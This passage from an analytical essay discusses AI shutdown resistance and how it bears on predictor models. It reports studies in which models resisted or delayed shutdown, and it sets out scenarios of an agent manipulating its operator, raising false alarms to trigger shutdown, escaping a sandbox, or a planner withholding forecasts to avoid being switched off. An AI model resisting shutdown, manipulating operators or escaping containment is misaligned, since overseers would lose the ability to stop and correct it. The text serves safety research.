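Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who sent the request. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it usually stopped for a fake one too. Doubt doesn't explain all the resistance, though, because in the sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models' responses expressed a preference for finishing the task first. Kimi treated a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop as a reason to hurry.

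These tests would miss the kind of influence most relevant to a predictor. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. At the plant, a forecast of 0.39 instead of 0.41 would keep the operator from requesting a shutdown.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behaviour. That evidence comes from few studies, narrow settings, or both, and none of the 19 studies gives strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

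The experiments do suggest one practical risk for predictors. If the data team asks a general-purpose language model to forecast every day until Sunday, a shutdown on Wednesday would leave the task unfinished, and the model may try to finish it no matter which scoring convention the team uses. The team should therefore say in its instructions that shutdown takes priority over the remaining forecasts, and explain how to comply.

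### The case for scepticism

Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. One common argument is that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and some of them may favour stopping. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on its goals and how it weighs them.

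Thorstad makes a similar reply to Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of a request to stop, which is evidence that carrying on could end badly. An agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep working until they ask it to stop, and then to stop.

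He also gives four reasons for caution about the results of Schlatter and colleagues. None of the models would have caused serious harm by continuing, the study used a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions eliminated that resistance in later tests. Biyani and colleagues have since found some non-compliance in all seven of their models and across many tasks, which weakens the objections about the single task and the single model. The objection about harm still applies, because their tests didn't involve catastrophes either.

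Thorstad's reassurance relies on the agent caring about what people want, so it applies less well to a disinterested predictor, which is meant to have no such preferences. A shutdown request may change the predictor's forecasts, but it doesn't give the predictor a reason to comply. Safety then has to come from the predictor having no reason to resist, and from an off switch that works without its help.

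Thorstad also warns that methods for preventing resistance can make agents less useful. His example is a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In a simple grid world, an agent can collect more coins if it first presses a button that extends its time from two steps to five. The trained agent chooses the shorter life half the time and gives up the extra coins. Adding coins to the longer route can make this loss arbitrarily large.

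A neutral predictor doesn't have to make this sacrifice, because it can forecast accurately in an episode of any length. The data team bears the burdens of neutrality instead.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just outside it. The AI does useful work as long as it can't get out, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it should be able to escape the inner sandbox, and it then switches itself off.

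A plain sum of losses accidentally gives a predictor a similar goal. In the two-forecast example, its best first report was 0.525, with an expected total loss of 0.374. If the data team gives it a button to switch itself off after its first forecast, it can report an honest 0.4 and press the button, for an expected total loss of 0.24. It then has no reason to mislead the engineer, but the plant never gets a second forecast.

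Conitzer's inner sandbox is meant to prevent this by keeping the button out of the system's reach until the system is dangerous. To guard against manipulation, he suggests opening the sandbox when the system solves puzzles about other people's beliefs and intentions. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people who use the system. This is hard to arrange at the plant, because the predictor can make the engineer switch it off just by reporting slightly over 0.4, and no useful puzzle could be easier than that.

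A predictor whose goal is to be shut down, but which can't reach the button itself, has an incentive to raise false alarms. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the payoff for shutdown is too high, an agent will give up some of its other payoff to make a shutdown more likely, and it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press the button.

Conitzer describes other dangers himself:

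- The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off.
- It might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make its plan more likely to succeed.
- People might come to depend on a system that one day finds a way to switch itself off.
- Operators might respond to each shutdown by turning the system back on and making the button harder to reach.
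- The AI might waste its time looking for a way out.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that any dangerous set of capabilities includes enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers will first test an AI that can escape but isn't yet dangerous. It also requires that this AI press the button immediately and that the developers then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and offers the plan as a possible addition to other safety measures.

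### Predictors inside systems with goals

Even a perfectly neutral predictor can help another program resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using their predictor as part of an agentic system, one that acts to achieve goals. Suppose a planning program at the plant earns credit for every hour of production and decides when the engineer sees each forecast. It queries the predictor for the probability that he will shut the plant down under each option. The predictor reports its actual estimates, which are 0.3 if he sees the forecast at eight in the morning and 0.1 if he sees it after the shift change, so the planner withholds the forecast until after the shift change. More accurate forecasts would help the planner avoid shutdown, and the planner would keep running if the predictor were switched off.

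Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail for such systems. Before the system acts or releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability *p* that this will cause a specified harm. The guardrail withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), exceed the log-odds under withholding by more than a set threshold. A fallback policy can then take over. To restrain the planner, the data team would have to list interference with the engineer's shutdown decision among the harms.

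The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because the same increase in probability raises the log-odds more for a rare harm than for a moderately likely one. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, while raising it from 30% to 40% increases them by only 0.44. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the first change and allow the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk.

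Withholding a forecast can also be dangerous. In an earlier example, the predictor's warnings reduced the probability of a leak from 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose releasing a warning would also raise, from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability that the engineer wrongly postpones a shutdown. A guardrail that checks only for postponed shutdowns would withhold the warning and triple the risk of a leak. The data team has to include leaks in the comparison and decide what the plant does when no forecast arrives.

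The same applies to switching the predictor off, which withholds all its later forecasts. If the engineer asks what would happen, an honest predictor forecasts that the leak risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. This may persuade him to leave it on, but giving him an accurate forecast isn't resisting shutdown. If inspectors were ready to take over and could keep the risk at 0.01, the same predictor would forecast 0.01, and the engineer could switch it off without making a leak more likely.
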